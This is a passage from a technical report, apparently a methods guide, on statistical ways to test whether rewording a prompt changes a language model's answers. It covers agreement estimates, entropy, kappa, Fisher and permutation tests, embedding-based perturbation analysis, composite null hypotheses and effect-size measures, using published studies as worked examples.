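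The same rule applies when answers are lists rather than labels. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) scored repeats by Jaccard overlap, the number of items two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. It sent 50 prompts about commercial recommendations 30 times each to four model configurations within one day, interleaving the calls, and computed separate overlaps for the recommendations and for the web domains that the models retrieved. A floor for one cannot be used for the other. A floor measured on different prompts from those in the rewording test is valid only if the two sets of prompts are about equally noisy.

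Some researchers instead use the flip rate under an ordinary paraphrase as the baseline. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer on 14.1%. This is good evidence that the model is not especially sensitive to gender on these questions. But the 14.1% combines run-to-run noise with the effect of wording, and only repeated runs of the same prompt can separate the two. The researchers also sampled unchanged prompts repeatedly for another medical dataset. A test of whether paraphrasing changes the answer can't use a paraphrase as its baseline, so it needs these repeated runs.

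### Estimating agreement from a few repeats

The tester usually has to estimate self-agreement from counts. Turning the counts into proportions and adding their squares gives an estimate that is too high on average, because it pairs each answer with itself as well as with the others, and an answer always matches itself. With *n* repeats and a true self-agreement *S*, the average overstatement is $(1-S)/n$. For the source prompt with five repeats, the method gives 0.744 on average instead of 0.68.

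The overstatement matters because cross-agreement has no such bias. If the model approves 80% of the time on both prompts and the tester runs each prompt five times, the squared proportions will produce an average excess of 6.4 points, more than the 4 points in the running case, even though the rewording has no effect.

The remedy is to count only pairs of distinct repeats. If answer *k* appears $c_k$ times in *n* calls, the share of pairs that match is

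$$\hat{S} = \frac{\sum_k c_k (c_k - 1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

Each pair matches with probability *S*, so the share of pairs that match is an unbiased estimate of *S* for any *n* of two or more. For cross-agreement, the tester pairs every source answer with every follow-up answer and takes the share of pairs that match.

In the example with 50 calls to each prompt, the source produced 40 approvals and the follow-up produced 30. Self-agreement is (40 × 39 + 10 × 9)/(50 × 49) = 0.673 for the source and, by the same formula, 0.510 for the follow-up. Cross-agreement is (40 × 30 + 10 × 20)/2,500 = 0.560. The estimated excess is mean self-agreement minus cross-agreement, 0.592 − 0.560, or 3.2 points, compared with 4.0 points from squared proportions. An unbiased estimate can be negative even though the true value cannot. Rounding negative estimates up to zero brings the bias back when testers average over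 many prompts, so it is better to leave them as they are.

The estimate is unbiased but, with few repeats, very uncertain. Its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{S}) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\Big[2(n-2)\big(\textstyle\sum_k p_k^3 - S^2\big) + S - S^2\Big].$$

The term with $n-2$ accounts for pairs that share a call. Twenty repeats form 190 pairs, but one unusual answer affects nineteen of them. A tester who treated the pairs as independent would calculate a standard error of 3 points for the source prompt instead of the correct 11. The table gives the correct standard errors for the running case, in percentage points.

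| Repeats of each prompt | Source self-agreement (true value 68) | Follow-up self-agreement (true value 52) | Excess disagreement (true value 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47 | 50 | 39 |
| 5 | 24 | 18 | 17 |
| 20 | 11 | 6 | 6 |

With two repeats, the estimate for one prompt is either 0 or 100%, so it gives almost no information about that prompt. Two repeats can still be enough for an average over many prompts. With 250 prompts like this one, the standard error of the average excess would be about 2.5 points. With five repeats, a tester can do little more than tell a very steady prompt from a very unsteady one.

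Even at twenty repeats, the standard error of the excess is larger than the excess itself. Twenty repeats can still contain evidence of a shift, because the standard error depends on the size of the shift. If both prompts were at 80%, the standard error would be about 2.3 points instead of 6. Dividing the estimate by its standard error is therefore not a reliable test for a shift.

### What entropy adds and hides

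Normalised entropy is another common measure of how spread out a model's answers are:

$$-\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k,$$

where *K* is the number of possible answers. It is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if all the answers are equally likely. The source prompt scores 0.72 and the follow-up 0.97. Entropy gives more weight to rare answers than self-agreement does, which helps if a rare answer would be serious, and the division by log *K* makes it easier to compare questions with different numbers of options.

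The Fragility study computed the entropy of the verdicts from 15 samples for each of 200 everyday moral conflicts, with five possible verdicts. The averages ranged from 0.043 for GPT-4.1 to 0.157 for DeepSeek V3. These averages are hard to translate into a noise floor because different patterns of disagreement can produce the same average. One dissenting verdict among 15 gives an entropy of 0.15, so DeepSeek's average could come from about one dissenter in every conflict, or from 37% of the conflicts splitting eight to seven and the rest being unanimous. Two random runs would disagree about 13% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second.

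Entropy estimates from a few repeats are also too low on average, and no formula corrects this exactly for every answer distribution. With five repeats of the source prompt, the average estimate would be 0.55, while the true value is 0.72.

Neither entropy nor self-agreement can show which answer the model prefers. If a rewording turns 80% approval into 80% disapproval, both measures stay the same, while cross-agreement drops to 0.32 and the excess rises to 36 points.

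Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, avoid that blind spot by pooling the answers to 30 versions of a prompt and taking the normalised entropy of the pool, which they call sensitivity. But this measure combines sampling noise with the effect of wording. A model that answers 50–50 on every version scores 1, and so does a model that always approves on half the versions and never on the other half. Errica and colleagues treat uncertainty on an unchanged prompt as separate from sensitivity. They ran their models at temperature zero with a fixed seed, so wording probably accounts for most of the sensitivity they found, but a tester who uses the measure at a higher temperature cannot assume the same.

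Subtracting the average entropy of the individual prompts from the entropy of the pool removes the noise. In the running case, the pool is 70–30, with an entropy of 0.881, and the two prompts average 0.846. The difference, 0.035, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which plays the same role for entropy as excess disagreement does for agreement. Yang and colleagues computed it from the probabilities the model assigned to each answer and found it far better than flip rates at detecting effects. Entropy estimates based on answer counts are biased, so excess disagreement is more practical for a tester who has only counts.

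### What kappa adds and hides

Kappa corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_e}{1 - A_e},$$

where *A* is the observed agreement over a set of questions and $A_e$ is the agreement to expect if the answers were unrelated to the questions. A model that ignores the question and says "acceptable" 95% of the time agrees with itself in 90.5% of cases, and its kappa is zero. In the puzzles used by Jiang and Zhai, which ask whether one person in a line is ahead of another, the small model Qwen3.5-9B gave matching answers to two versions of 75.3% of the eight-person puzzles. Its average kappa over all puzzle sizes was 0.00. The agreement came largely from a habit of giving one answer.

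If a model gives the same answer to every question, kappa is undefined because its numerator and denominator are both zero. Kappa also cannot measure consistency on a single question, because repeats of one prompt are independent draws from the same distribution. The observed agreement therefore equals the chance agreement except for sampling error, and kappa is about zero however steady the model is.

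Kappa therefore needs a set of questions, and its value depends on which ones the tester chose. Suppose a model gives its minority answer 5% of the time on every question. Its kappa is 0.81 if it leans toward "acceptable" on half of the questions, but 0.61 if it leans that way on nine-tenths of them, even though the model is equally noisy on each question in both cases.

Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement using a separate answer rate for each of the two sets of answers, while Fleiss' kappa pools the rates and works for more than two sets. Jiang and Zhai, who also pool, show that when there are two possible answers, the two values for chance agreement differ by half the squared difference between the rates. If a rewording lowers approval across a set of questions from 80% to 60%, chance agreement is 0.58 with pooled rates and 0.56 with separate ones. The lower value gives a higher kappa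 for the same observed agreement, which partly hides the shift the test is meant to detect, so pooled rates suit an invariance relation better.

On rating scales, a weighted kappa gives partial credit for scores that are close but not identical. In the JudgeSense study, one judge, Gemma 4 31B, gave the same coherence score under both wordings for 84.8% of summaries. Its weighted kappa was 0.94, so most of the changes were small.

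Kappa, like raw agreement, depends on the settings. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89 for five identical runs on 100 samples per model, but only 0.39 at a temperature of 0.7. A tester who used 0.89 as the baseline for a product running at that temperature would mistake a lot of sampling noise for an effect of the wording.

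## How do you test whether one rewording changed the answers?

Estimates of excess disagreement vary from sample to sample, so a tester needs a rule for deciding when one is too large to be chance. Ordinary programs that draw random numbers pose the same problem, and in 2007 Guderlei and Mayer proposed statistical metamorphic testing to deal with it. The tester runs the program many times on the source input and many times on the follow-up, then applies a two-sample test, which calculates how likely chance alone is to make the two sets of outputs differ at least this much. Yoo notes in *Metamorphic Testing of Stochastic Optimisation* that Guderlei and Mayer tried the method only on a routine for the inverse of the normal distribution, which can turn evenly spread random numbers into numbers that follow a bell curve.

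Yoo extended the method to simulated annealing, a search procedure that sometimes accepts a worse solution to avoid getting stuck. The program chose which features to include in a software product's next release while staying within a budget. Reordering the list of features should change the quality of the choice only by chance, so Yoo ran the program repeatedly on both lists and compared the scores.

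Rounds and Kanewala (2018), in *Systematic Testing of Genetic Algorithms*, applied the method to programs that search for better solutions by combining and mutating earlier ones. They wrote 17 relations and rewrote three that failed too often. A significant difference shows that a relation does not hold, but the relation may be wrong rather than the program.

In *Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems*, Rehman and Izurieta (2025) examined two programs that train neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Training starts from random settings, so two networks trained on the same images can disagree about a patient. For each of seven relations, such as blurring every X-ray slightly, they trained 30 networks on the original images and 30 on the changed ones, then compared the two groups' predictions for the same patient.

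They also planted seven faults in each program. In one program, comparing the majority predictions exposed zero to four of the faults, depending on the relation, while comparing the networks' probability scores exposed five or six. With all seven relations combined, every method exposed six faults. The remaining fault made every network give the same output for every X-ray, so the outputs for the original and changed images always matched. A language model that answered "acceptable" to everything would also pass every invariance test.

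### Fisher's exact test

Rehman and Izurieta used Fisher's exact test where the counts were too small for the usual approximations, and it suits one-word verdicts for the same reason. Suppose the tester calls each version of the friend's question 20 times and gets "acceptable" 16 times on the source and 12 times on the follow-up. That makes 28 approvals among 40 answers. If the rewording has no effect, luck alone decides which answers ended up with which prompt, as if someone had shuffled 40 cards, 28 of them marked "acceptable", and dealt 20 to each prompt. The probability that the source prompt receives exactly *x* approvals is

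$$P(x) = \frac{\binom{28}{x}\binom{12}{20-x}}{\binom{40}{20}},$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. To get the two-sided p-value, which counts a gap in either direction, the tester adds up the probabilities of all splits at least as uneven as the observed one.

| Approvals for the two prompts, in either order | Probability if the rewording has no effect | p-value when the tester observes this split |
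|---|---|---|
| 14 and 14 | 26.9% | 1 |
| 15 and 13 | 43.0% | 0.73 |
| 16 and 12 | 21.8% | 0.30 |
| 17 and 11 | 6.9% | 0.08 |
| 18 and 10 | 1.3% | 0.014 |
| 19 and 9, or more uneven | 0.1% | about 0.001 or less |

A split at least as uneven as 16 and 12 turns up in 30% of deals, so the p-value is 0.30. The approximate calculation from the start of the report gave 0.17 for the same counts. The two differ so much because, with so few answers, only the p-values in the right-hand column are possible. With a 0.05 cut-off, a tester cannot declare a violation until the split reaches 18 and 10, and chance produces a split at least that uneven only 1.4% of the time. Fisher's test therefore raises fewer false alarms than the cut-off allows, but it also misses more real shifts.

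The same proportions become much stronger evidence as the number of calls grows, and the two methods come closer together.

| Calls per prompt | Approvals | Fisher's p-value | Approximate p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 and 12 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 40 and 30 | 0.049 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 80 and 60 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

### The permutation test

Instead of using a formula, the tester can let a computer do the shuffling:

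1. Choose a measure of how far apart the two sets of answers are, and calculate it for the real data.
2. Pool all the answers, shuffle them, and deal them into two piles of the original sizes.
3. Calculate the same measure for the two piles.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say *B* times, and count how often the shuffled piles are at least as far apart as the real data.

The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{count}}{1 + B}.$$

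The added 1s count the real arrangement as one of the possible arrangements. Without them, the p-value could be zero, which no finite number of shuffles can justify. With them, the smallest possible p-value from 999 shuffles is 0.001.

There are about 138 billion ways to split 40 answers into two groups of 20. If the tester measures the gap in approvals for every split, the result is exactly Fisher's 0.30, and a few thousand random shuffles come close to it.

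Shuffling works with almost any measure, including excess disagreement. For 16 and 12 approvals, the unbiased estimate of the excess is 1.9 points. With two possible answers and equal numbers of calls, a larger gap in approvals always gives a larger excess, so the p-value again matches Fisher's. Needing a standard error was the obstacle to judging the excess directly. The shuffling test doesn't need one, because the shuffles show how much the excess varies when there is no shift.

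With more than two possible verdicts, a test based on the excess can detect any change in the answer distribution if the tester makes enough calls. *AgentProv* (2026), a method for auditing companies that sell access to AI agents, relies on this property to compare how often two agents choose each of their tools.

A measure suited to a particular kind of change needs fewer calls to detect it. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) notes that a permutation test on averages is more powerful when opinions move in one direction, while a chi-squared test, which compares the counts of each answer, is better at detecting changes in the shape of the distribution. Suppose a model always rates the friend's lie 3 out of 5, and after a rewording gives 1 half the time and 5 the other half. The average is still 3, so a test on averages can't detect the change,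 however many calls the tester makes. For a relation under which approval must not rise, the tester should count only the shuffles in which approval rises at least as much as in the real data. The tester has to choose the measure before seeing the answers, because trying several and keeping the smallest p-value produces too many false alarms.

Shuffling all the answers together assumes that, if the rewording has no effect, any answer is equally likely to have come from any call. A model that drifts during the test breaks this assumption. If the tester made the calls in pairs, with the order chosen at random, the tester can fix this by swapping answers only within each pair. The belief-update study did something similar by swapping each simulated opinion only with the human opinion it was meant to match.

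### A non-significant result is not a pass

A test with 20 calls per prompt usually misses even a 20-point shift, so a p-value of 0.30 does not show that the rewording is harmless. Yoo's procedure still returns "pass" whenever the test finds no significant difference, so a company can make its model more likely to pass by making fewer calls.

*LANTERN* (2026), which measures how well language models cope with altered exam questions, makes the same mistake. It compares word frequencies in the original and altered questions, gets a p-value of 0.975, and concludes that the two sets follow the same distribution. That p-value shows only that the two sets hardly differed by the measure the paper used.

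In *Testing Randomized Software by Means of Statistical Hypothesis Tests*, Guderlei, Mayer and colleagues consider passing a faulty program a much worse error than rejecting a correct one. They describe earlier work that reversed the hypotheses when testing image-processing software, so that the program counted as faulty until the data showed otherwise. A tester who wants to conclude that a relation holds needs a similar reversal and has to decide beforehand what difference is small enough to ignore.

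### Comparing whole texts

When a model answers in paragraphs, the tester may never see the same answer twice. Estimated self-agreement and cross-agreement are then both zero, so a test based on exact matches can't detect a change. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, faced this problem when checking whether companies that host open models were serving the original or an altered version. They replaced exact matches with a partial score, the number of positions at which two texts have the same token. Apart from this change, their statistic is twice the excess disagreement.

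In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten texts per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect altered models. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 commercial services and found that 11 differed from the originals. But *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that two copies of the same model can differ greatly on this kind of measure when they run on different software. Anyone testing a rewording should therefore send both prompts to the same service.

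Comparing tokens position by position works poorly for moral advice. If one answer begins with an extra "Well," every later token shifts by a place or two and the answers no longer line up, even though the advice is the same.

### Distribution-based perturbation analysis

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) compares texts by meaning instead. Its method, distribution-based perturbation analysis, starts by collecting the same number of answers to each prompt. A separate embedding model then converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for texts with similar meanings. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation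 therapy" should score close to 1.

Next, the researchers compute two sets of similarities. The first covers every pair of source answers and shows how much the model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same. The second covers every pairing of a source answer with a follow-up answer. With 20 answers per prompt, the first set contains 190 similarities and the second contains 400. The effect size is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions of similarities, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ more.

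To get the p-value, Rauba and colleagues shuffle the 40 answers rather than the 590 similarities. Each answer is used in many similarities, so shuffling the similarities as if they were independent could make noise look highly significant. After each shuffle, they rebuild both collections of similarities from the new piles of answers and recalculate the divergence. They then calculate the p-value with the permutation test formula. The shuffles reuse the same answers, so they require no further calls to the model.

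The method never compares follow-up answers with each other, so it can miss the same changes as a test that repeats only the source prompt. If the source produces two different messages equally often and the follow-up always produces one of them, the divergence stays close to zero however many answers the tester collects. Fisher's test on the corresponding verdicts, 10 approvals out of 20 against 20 out of 20, gives a p-value of about 0.0004. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025), a related paper by the same three researchers, avoids the problem by using energy distance, which also includes the similarities among follow-up answers.

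### The persona study

Rauba and colleagues tried the method on nine models by putting an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" before a healthcare question. They expected four medical roles (doctor, nurse, medical practitioner and medical supervisor) to leave the answers unchanged, and four others (comedian, robot from the future, child, and reviewer for the research conference NeurIPS) to change them. The table gives the range of effect sizes for each group and the number with p-values below 0.05.

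| Model | Medical roles: effect sizes | Significant | Other roles: effect sizes | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.20–0.25 | 0 of 4 | 0.15–0.32 | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.17–0.21 | 0 of 4 | 0.24–0.33 | 3 of 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.20–0.25 | 0 of 4 | 0.19–0.36 | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-2 | 0.19–0.33 | 2 of 4 | 0.17–0.27 | 1 of 4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.17–0.41 | 3 of 4 | 0.14–0.23 | 0 of 4 |
| SmolLM-135M | 0.13–0.29 | 1 of 4 | 0.12–0.28 | 1 of 4 |
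| Phi-3-mini | 0.16–0.25 | 0 of 4 | 0.20–0.24 | 0 of 4 |
| MagicPrompt | 0.13–0.26 | 0 of 4 | 0.17–0.25 | 0 of 4 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.20–0.31 | 1 of 4 | 0.20–0.37 | 1 of 4 |

The researchers conclude that the two large models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, respond to roles as expected and that the smaller models are less robust. The table supports this only in part. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smaller models, shows the same pattern as GPT-3.5. Phi-3-mini and MagicPrompt show no significant change for any role, which could mean that the role instruction has no effect on their answers or that their answers vary too much for the test to detect one. Some of the 18 significant results may also be false positives, since there were 72 tests.

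The effect sizes are hard to interpret on their own. The divergence between two finite samples is almost always above zero, even when the prompts have identical answer distributions, so an effect size of 0.20 may be entirely noise. For example, acting as a nurse has an effect size of 0.24 for both Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, but only Gemma's result is significant.

### How the results depend on the embedding and the length of the prompt

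The finding that medical roles leave GPT-3.5's answers unchanged depends on which embedding model the researchers used. With their usual one, OpenAI's ada-002, none of the medical roles had a significant effect, but all of them did when the researchers repeated the persona test with each of three alternatives. This comparison appears to have tested GPT-3.5, because its ada-002 figures are identical to those for GPT-3.5 in the main study.

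This looks like a non-significant result being mistaken for no effect. It would be surprising if "Act as a doctor" changed nothing at all in a model's answers, and three of the four embedding models detected a change. The change was also small by their measurements. With Jasper, one of the three, the effect size was 0.07 for the doctor and 0.48 for the child. Rauba and colleagues rightly emphasise that the child has the largest effect with every embedding they use, but a pass-or-fail test depends on the p-values.

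The choice of distance measure also affects the result. In a comparison of six measures, the changes were significant for all eight roles under all three versions of energy distance, but for only two roles, the reviewer and the child, under Jensen–Shannon divergence. Rauba and colleagues advise against word-overlap measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which are sensitive to small changes in phrasing.

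The researchers also varied prompt length from 100 to 900 tokens. At 800 and 900 tokens, none of the eight roles had a significant effect. A one-line instruction may have less influence in a long prompt, or the test may be less able to detect that influence. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. The results at 600 tokens are odder, because three of the four medical roles had significant effects while the comedian and the robot did not.

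In another experiment, the researchers kept the prompt fixed and compared other models' answers with GPT-4's. Only SmolLM's and Llama-3.1's answers differed significantly. Gao and colleagues could tell apart every pair of models with 100% power, except for pairs within the Llama family. Some of this difference is expected, because two models can give the same advice in different words and only Gao and colleagues' test is designed to detect differences in wording. Gao and colleagues also used many more texts, about 250 from each model.

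Rauba and colleagues describe their paper as conceptual and call for clearer guidance on choosing distances and embeddings. Until then, a tester should fix both choices in advance. The tester should also check them on a rewording known to change the answer and on repeats of a single prompt, where about 5% of comparisons should be significant at the 0.05 level.

### Irrelevant and relevant changes to a patient's record

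Rauba and colleagues built such a check into another experiment. They gave models descriptions of patients and asked for heart disease recommendations under guidelines from NICE, which advises England's health service on treatment. Some changes to the descriptions were controls, such as a different name, and should not have affected the recommendation. Target changes, such as a new cholesterol value that moved the patient into another risk group, should have changed it. For any cut-off, the researchers could then calculate the share of each type that produced a significant result.

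They call the share for control changes the false positive rate, but it can include real differences as well as chance results. If a model ignores patients' names completely, the test will still find a significant difference in about 5% of cases at the 0.05 level. If the rate is well above 5%, the model probably does give different advice to patients with different names, and the test is correctly detecting a fault in the model.

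The best model depended on the false positive rate the user would accept. Phi-3 detected the most target changes at 1%, and Mistral-7B did at 5%. A model that always gave the same recommendation would do well on the control changes but fail on the target changes, so including both kinds catches the fault that Rehman and Izurieta's seven relations missed.

### Changes of wording without a change of verdict

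A test on whole texts can find a significant difference even if the model's judgments stay the same. Suppose that when the question about the lie begins with "In order to spare a friend's feelings", the model tends to open its answer by discussing feelings but still approves of the lie 80% of the time. With enough answers, a test based on embeddings will probably detect the new opening, while Fisher's test on the verdicts will correctly find no significant difference. An embedding test can also miss a real shift in judgment, because two long answers that weigh the same considerations and differ only in whether the last line reads "acceptable" or "unacceptable" may have very similar embeddings.

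| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher's test on verdicts | A shift in how often each verdict occurs | Changes in reasoning or tone; small shifts when there are few calls |
| Permutation test on average ratings | A shift up or down the scale | A change in spread that leaves the average the same |
| Exact matches between whole texts | In principle, any change at all | Almost everything, if no text occurs twice |
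| Distribution-based perturbation analysis | A shift in meaning that the embedding registers | A reversed verdict in otherwise similar texts; some changes in how varied the answers are |

For value judgments, it makes sense to ask for a one-word verdict along with any explanation, and to use the test on verdicts to decide whether the relation holds. The test on whole texts can then show separately whether the explanations changed.

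A p-value can be evidence that the rewording changed the answers, but it doesn't show how they changed. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a way to find out. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference in plain words. The researchers then test whether that description can be used to tell apart the two groups' answers to other prompts, with the group labels hidden. A tester could use this method to learn that the reworded question produces longer answers or more warnings, and then judge whether that matters.

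With enough calls, a test on free text will detect almost any rewording, because most changes to a prompt alter the probability of at least some words in the answers. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) points out that standard tests can therefore report differences that the user does not care about.

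## How large must a difference be before the relation counts as violated?

One-word verdicts have the same problem as free text. Almost any rewording shifts their probabilities a little, so whether a test rejects the hypothesis of identical distributions depends largely on how many calls the tester makes. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether the statistician Ronald Fisher was great. In 168,700 calls for each version, the model said "yes" 87.0% of the time about "RA Fisher" and 94.8% about "R.A. Fisher", and the p-value was almost zero.

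An eight-point shift is large for a difference of two full stops. However, the paper's text and its figure caption word the second question differently, and in the caption "great" has also become "a great man". If the caption is right, some of the shift may come from this change in wording, which a careful reader would notice.

With that many calls and a true approval rate of 80% on both prompts, chance rarely produces a gap of more than 0.3 points, so a test would detect shifts far too small to matter. About 6,500 calls per prompt are enough to detect a drop from 80% to 78% with 80% power. A tester with a large budget would therefore declare almost every invariance relation violated.

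### Comparing a rewording with other harmless rewordings

Acharyya and colleagues replace the hypothesis of identical distributions with a composite null hypothesis, which allows a range of distributions. The tester lists versions of a question that ought to be equivalent. Their "yes" rates range from *a* to *b*, and the null hypothesis is that the new prompt's rate lies in that range. The method covers only questions with two possible answers.

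Nobody knows *a* and *b* in advance, so the test works with samples:

1. Draw *m* versions at random from the list and call each one *r* times.
2. Call the new prompt *r* times.
3. Find the version whose "yes" rate is closest to the new prompt's rate, and call the gap between them *T*.
4. Declare a difference if *T* is larger than a threshold ε.

A pilot with 20 versions and 50 answers to each gives a rough estimate of the range. An algorithm then looks for the *m*, *r* and ε that give the most power within the budget while keeping false alarms below a chosen level. The probability of a false alarm is at most

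$$\left(1 - \frac{\epsilon - \sqrt{(\log r)/r}}{b-a}\right)^m + \frac{2m}{\sqrt{r}}.$$

The first term limits the chance that none of the sampled versions lies close to the new prompt, and the second limits the chance that the estimated rates are badly off. The bound goes to zero as the number of versions and the number of calls per version both grow, provided that the calls per version grow faster than the square of the number of versions. If ε shrinks slowly enough as they grow, the test will eventually detect any prompt outside the range. The proof assumes that the harmless versions' rates are spread evenly between *a* and *b*, but in the researchers' own data they were not.

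For the Fisher question, the list combined titles such as "Prof.", several forms of the name, "was a" or "worked as a", and "statistician" or "biostatistician". The test flagged "R.A. Fisher" far less often than an ordinary test does. It still detected the change when the researchers called Fisher a eugenicist, and with a large enough budget it also detected "geneticist". They ran the model at a temperature of 1.9, which makes its output probabilities more even, so the range might differ at the settings of a real product.

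The threshold makes the test more lenient than the range suggests. In one run, the estimated range was 89.8% to 100%, and the algorithm chose 26 versions, 192,307 calls per version and a threshold of 8.5 points. With those settings, a prompt with a "yes" rate of 83%, almost seven points below the range, would go undetected about 99% of the time.

The experiment made about 20 million calls, which took 100 hours on one graphics chip and cost about $200. The researchers give two million calls as the smallest budget that guarantees a false-alarm rate below 10%. By their formula, though, the run with 26 versions and five million calls guarantees only a rate below about 12%, because the second term alone is 2 × 26/√192,307 = 0.119. The formula covers the worst case, so the actual rate is probably much lower.

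A simpler check needs far fewer calls. Suppose the tester writes 40 harmless versions of the friend's question, picks one at random as the new prompt, and calls the model equally often with each. If nothing sets the new prompt apart, it has a 1 in 40 chance of getting the highest approval rate and the same chance of getting the lowest, so it will fall outside the range of the other 39 at most 5% of the time. This holds for any number of calls and any spread of rates. With 100 calls per version, the check takes 4,000 calls, but it can only detect shifts that stand out from both the spread of the versions and the sampling noise.

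Acharyya and colleagues leave testing the composite null on free text to future work. They tried an ordinary test on embedded answers to "Describe why you think RA Fisher was a great statistician", and it also found a difference too often when they added the full stops.

### Who decides which rewordings are harmless?

The tester decides which versions count as equivalent, and the verdict depends on that choice. Some readers would say that "Professor" adds a reason to think Fisher great, or that a biostatistician is not quite the same as a statistician. Each doubtful version the tester includes can widen the range and make the test more lenient.

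Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, also leave this decision to the person running the survey. They had language models play shoppers with different ages, jobs and incomes, and asked whether each shopper would buy a product described in a customer's message. To check for false alarms, they split 50 wordings of a message about sneakers into two groups and tested whether the shoppers preferred one group. At a cut-off of 0.05, two standard tests found a preference in more than 80% of trials in some settings. The tests treated each shopper as independent evidence, but a wording tended to push many shoppers in the same direction.

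The choice of list also creates a circularity for invariance relations. Suppose ten harmless versions of the friend's question get approval rates between 55% and 85%. The follow-up in the running case, at 60%, is inside that range, so the model passes. A steadier model with a range of 78% to 82% would fail with the same follow-up, so the first model passes because it is unstable. An invariance relation tests for sensitivity to harmless wording, so it makes little sense to use that sensitivity as the standard.

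The composite null is more useful when the tester wants to study a change of content and not the change of wording that comes with it. Yang and colleagues changed 100 medical cases in four ways, such as swapping the patient's gender or adding uncertain language, and asked two Llama models three questions about each case. In 14 of the 24 combinations of change, question and model, the effect was larger than sampling noise, but in 12 of those 14 it was not significantly larger than the effect of a paraphrase. A tester who had compared the changed cases only with repeats of the original prompts would have attributed all 14 effects to the change of content.

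The amount of rewording matters too. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased 5% of the tokens in a case, the smaller Llama model changed its answer to one of the questions 6% of the time, compared with 14% when they paraphrased 60%. A one-word change therefore needs to be compared with similarly small rewordings, because heavy ones would make almost any one-word change look harmless.

### Measures of the size of a shift

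A tester who doesn't want to define a harmless set can instead decide how large a shift is acceptable. That requires a measure of size, and the common measures give conflicting results.

The difference in probability is the simplest. In the running case, approval falls by 20 points. With more than two possible answers, the natural extension is total variation,

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|,$$

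which is the total probability that moves from some answers to others. With two answers, it equals the size of the difference. It has a direct meaning for users, because it is the smallest share of answers that must change to turn one distribution into the other. Estimates from counts are too high on average, since noise can only add to a sum of absolute values. If approval is 80% on both prompts, two samples of 100 calls will show an average total variation of about 4.5 points.

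Excess disagreement squares each answer's shift, so it also depends on how many answers share the change. If four answers lose 5 points each and four others gain 5 each, total variation is 20 points, as in the running case, but the excess is 1 point instead of 4.

Log-odds put probabilities on a scale that has no upper or lower limit. If the model approves with probability *p*, the log-odds of approval are

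$$\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where log is the natural logarithm. They are 0 at 50%, about 1.4 at 80% and about 2.9 at 95%. The last measure, whether the most frequent answer changes, needs no formula.

| Approval before and after | Difference, in points | Excess, in points | Most frequent answer changes | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% → 60% | −20 | 4 | No | −0.98 |
| 95% → 75% | −20 | 4 | No | −1.85 |
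| 55% → 45% | −10 | 1 | Yes | −0.40 |
| 99% → 97% | −2 | 0.04 | No | −1.12 |

The drop from 55% to 45% is the only one that changes the most frequent answer, yet it is the smallest in log-odds. The drop from 99% to 97% affects only two users in a hundred, but it is larger in log-odds than the drop in the running case.

### The same push moves an undecided model further

Suppose a rewording raises the log-odds of approval by 0.5 on every question. How far the probability moves depends on where it started.

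| Approval before | Approval after | Shift, in points | Single calls that disagree | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 12.2 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 87% | 6.8 | 27.9% | 0.47 |
| 95% | 97% | 1.9 | 7.8% | 0.04 |
| 99% | 99.4% | 0.4 | 1.6% | 0.002 |

A flip rate therefore depends on both the strength of the push and how undecided the model was. Subtracting the noise floor doesn't separate the two, because the excess in the first row is still about 40 times the excess in the third. If one model flips more often than another, it may be more sensitive to wording or just closer to 50–50 on the chosen questions. A tester can also raise or lower the number of violations by picking more or fewer questions on which the model is undecided. For the same reason, the entropy of the answers to the source prompt should predict flips.

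Yang and colleagues found a real effect that barely showed up in flip rates. They gave Qwen3-32B short biographies of professors and nurses, asked for the person's profession, and then swapped the gendered words. Making a biography female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, with a p-value far below 10⁻²⁰. But the swap flipped answers only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. The model was almost certain about most biographies, since the log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20. If log-odds with that spread were normally distributed around zero, a shift of 0.5 would flip only about 1% of the answers.

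Both results are correct. The change in log-odds shows that the model associates professors with men, and the flip rate shows that this association rarely changes the answer for these biographies. If an employer used the same model on people whose jobs were harder to guess, the same shift in log-odds could change many more answers.

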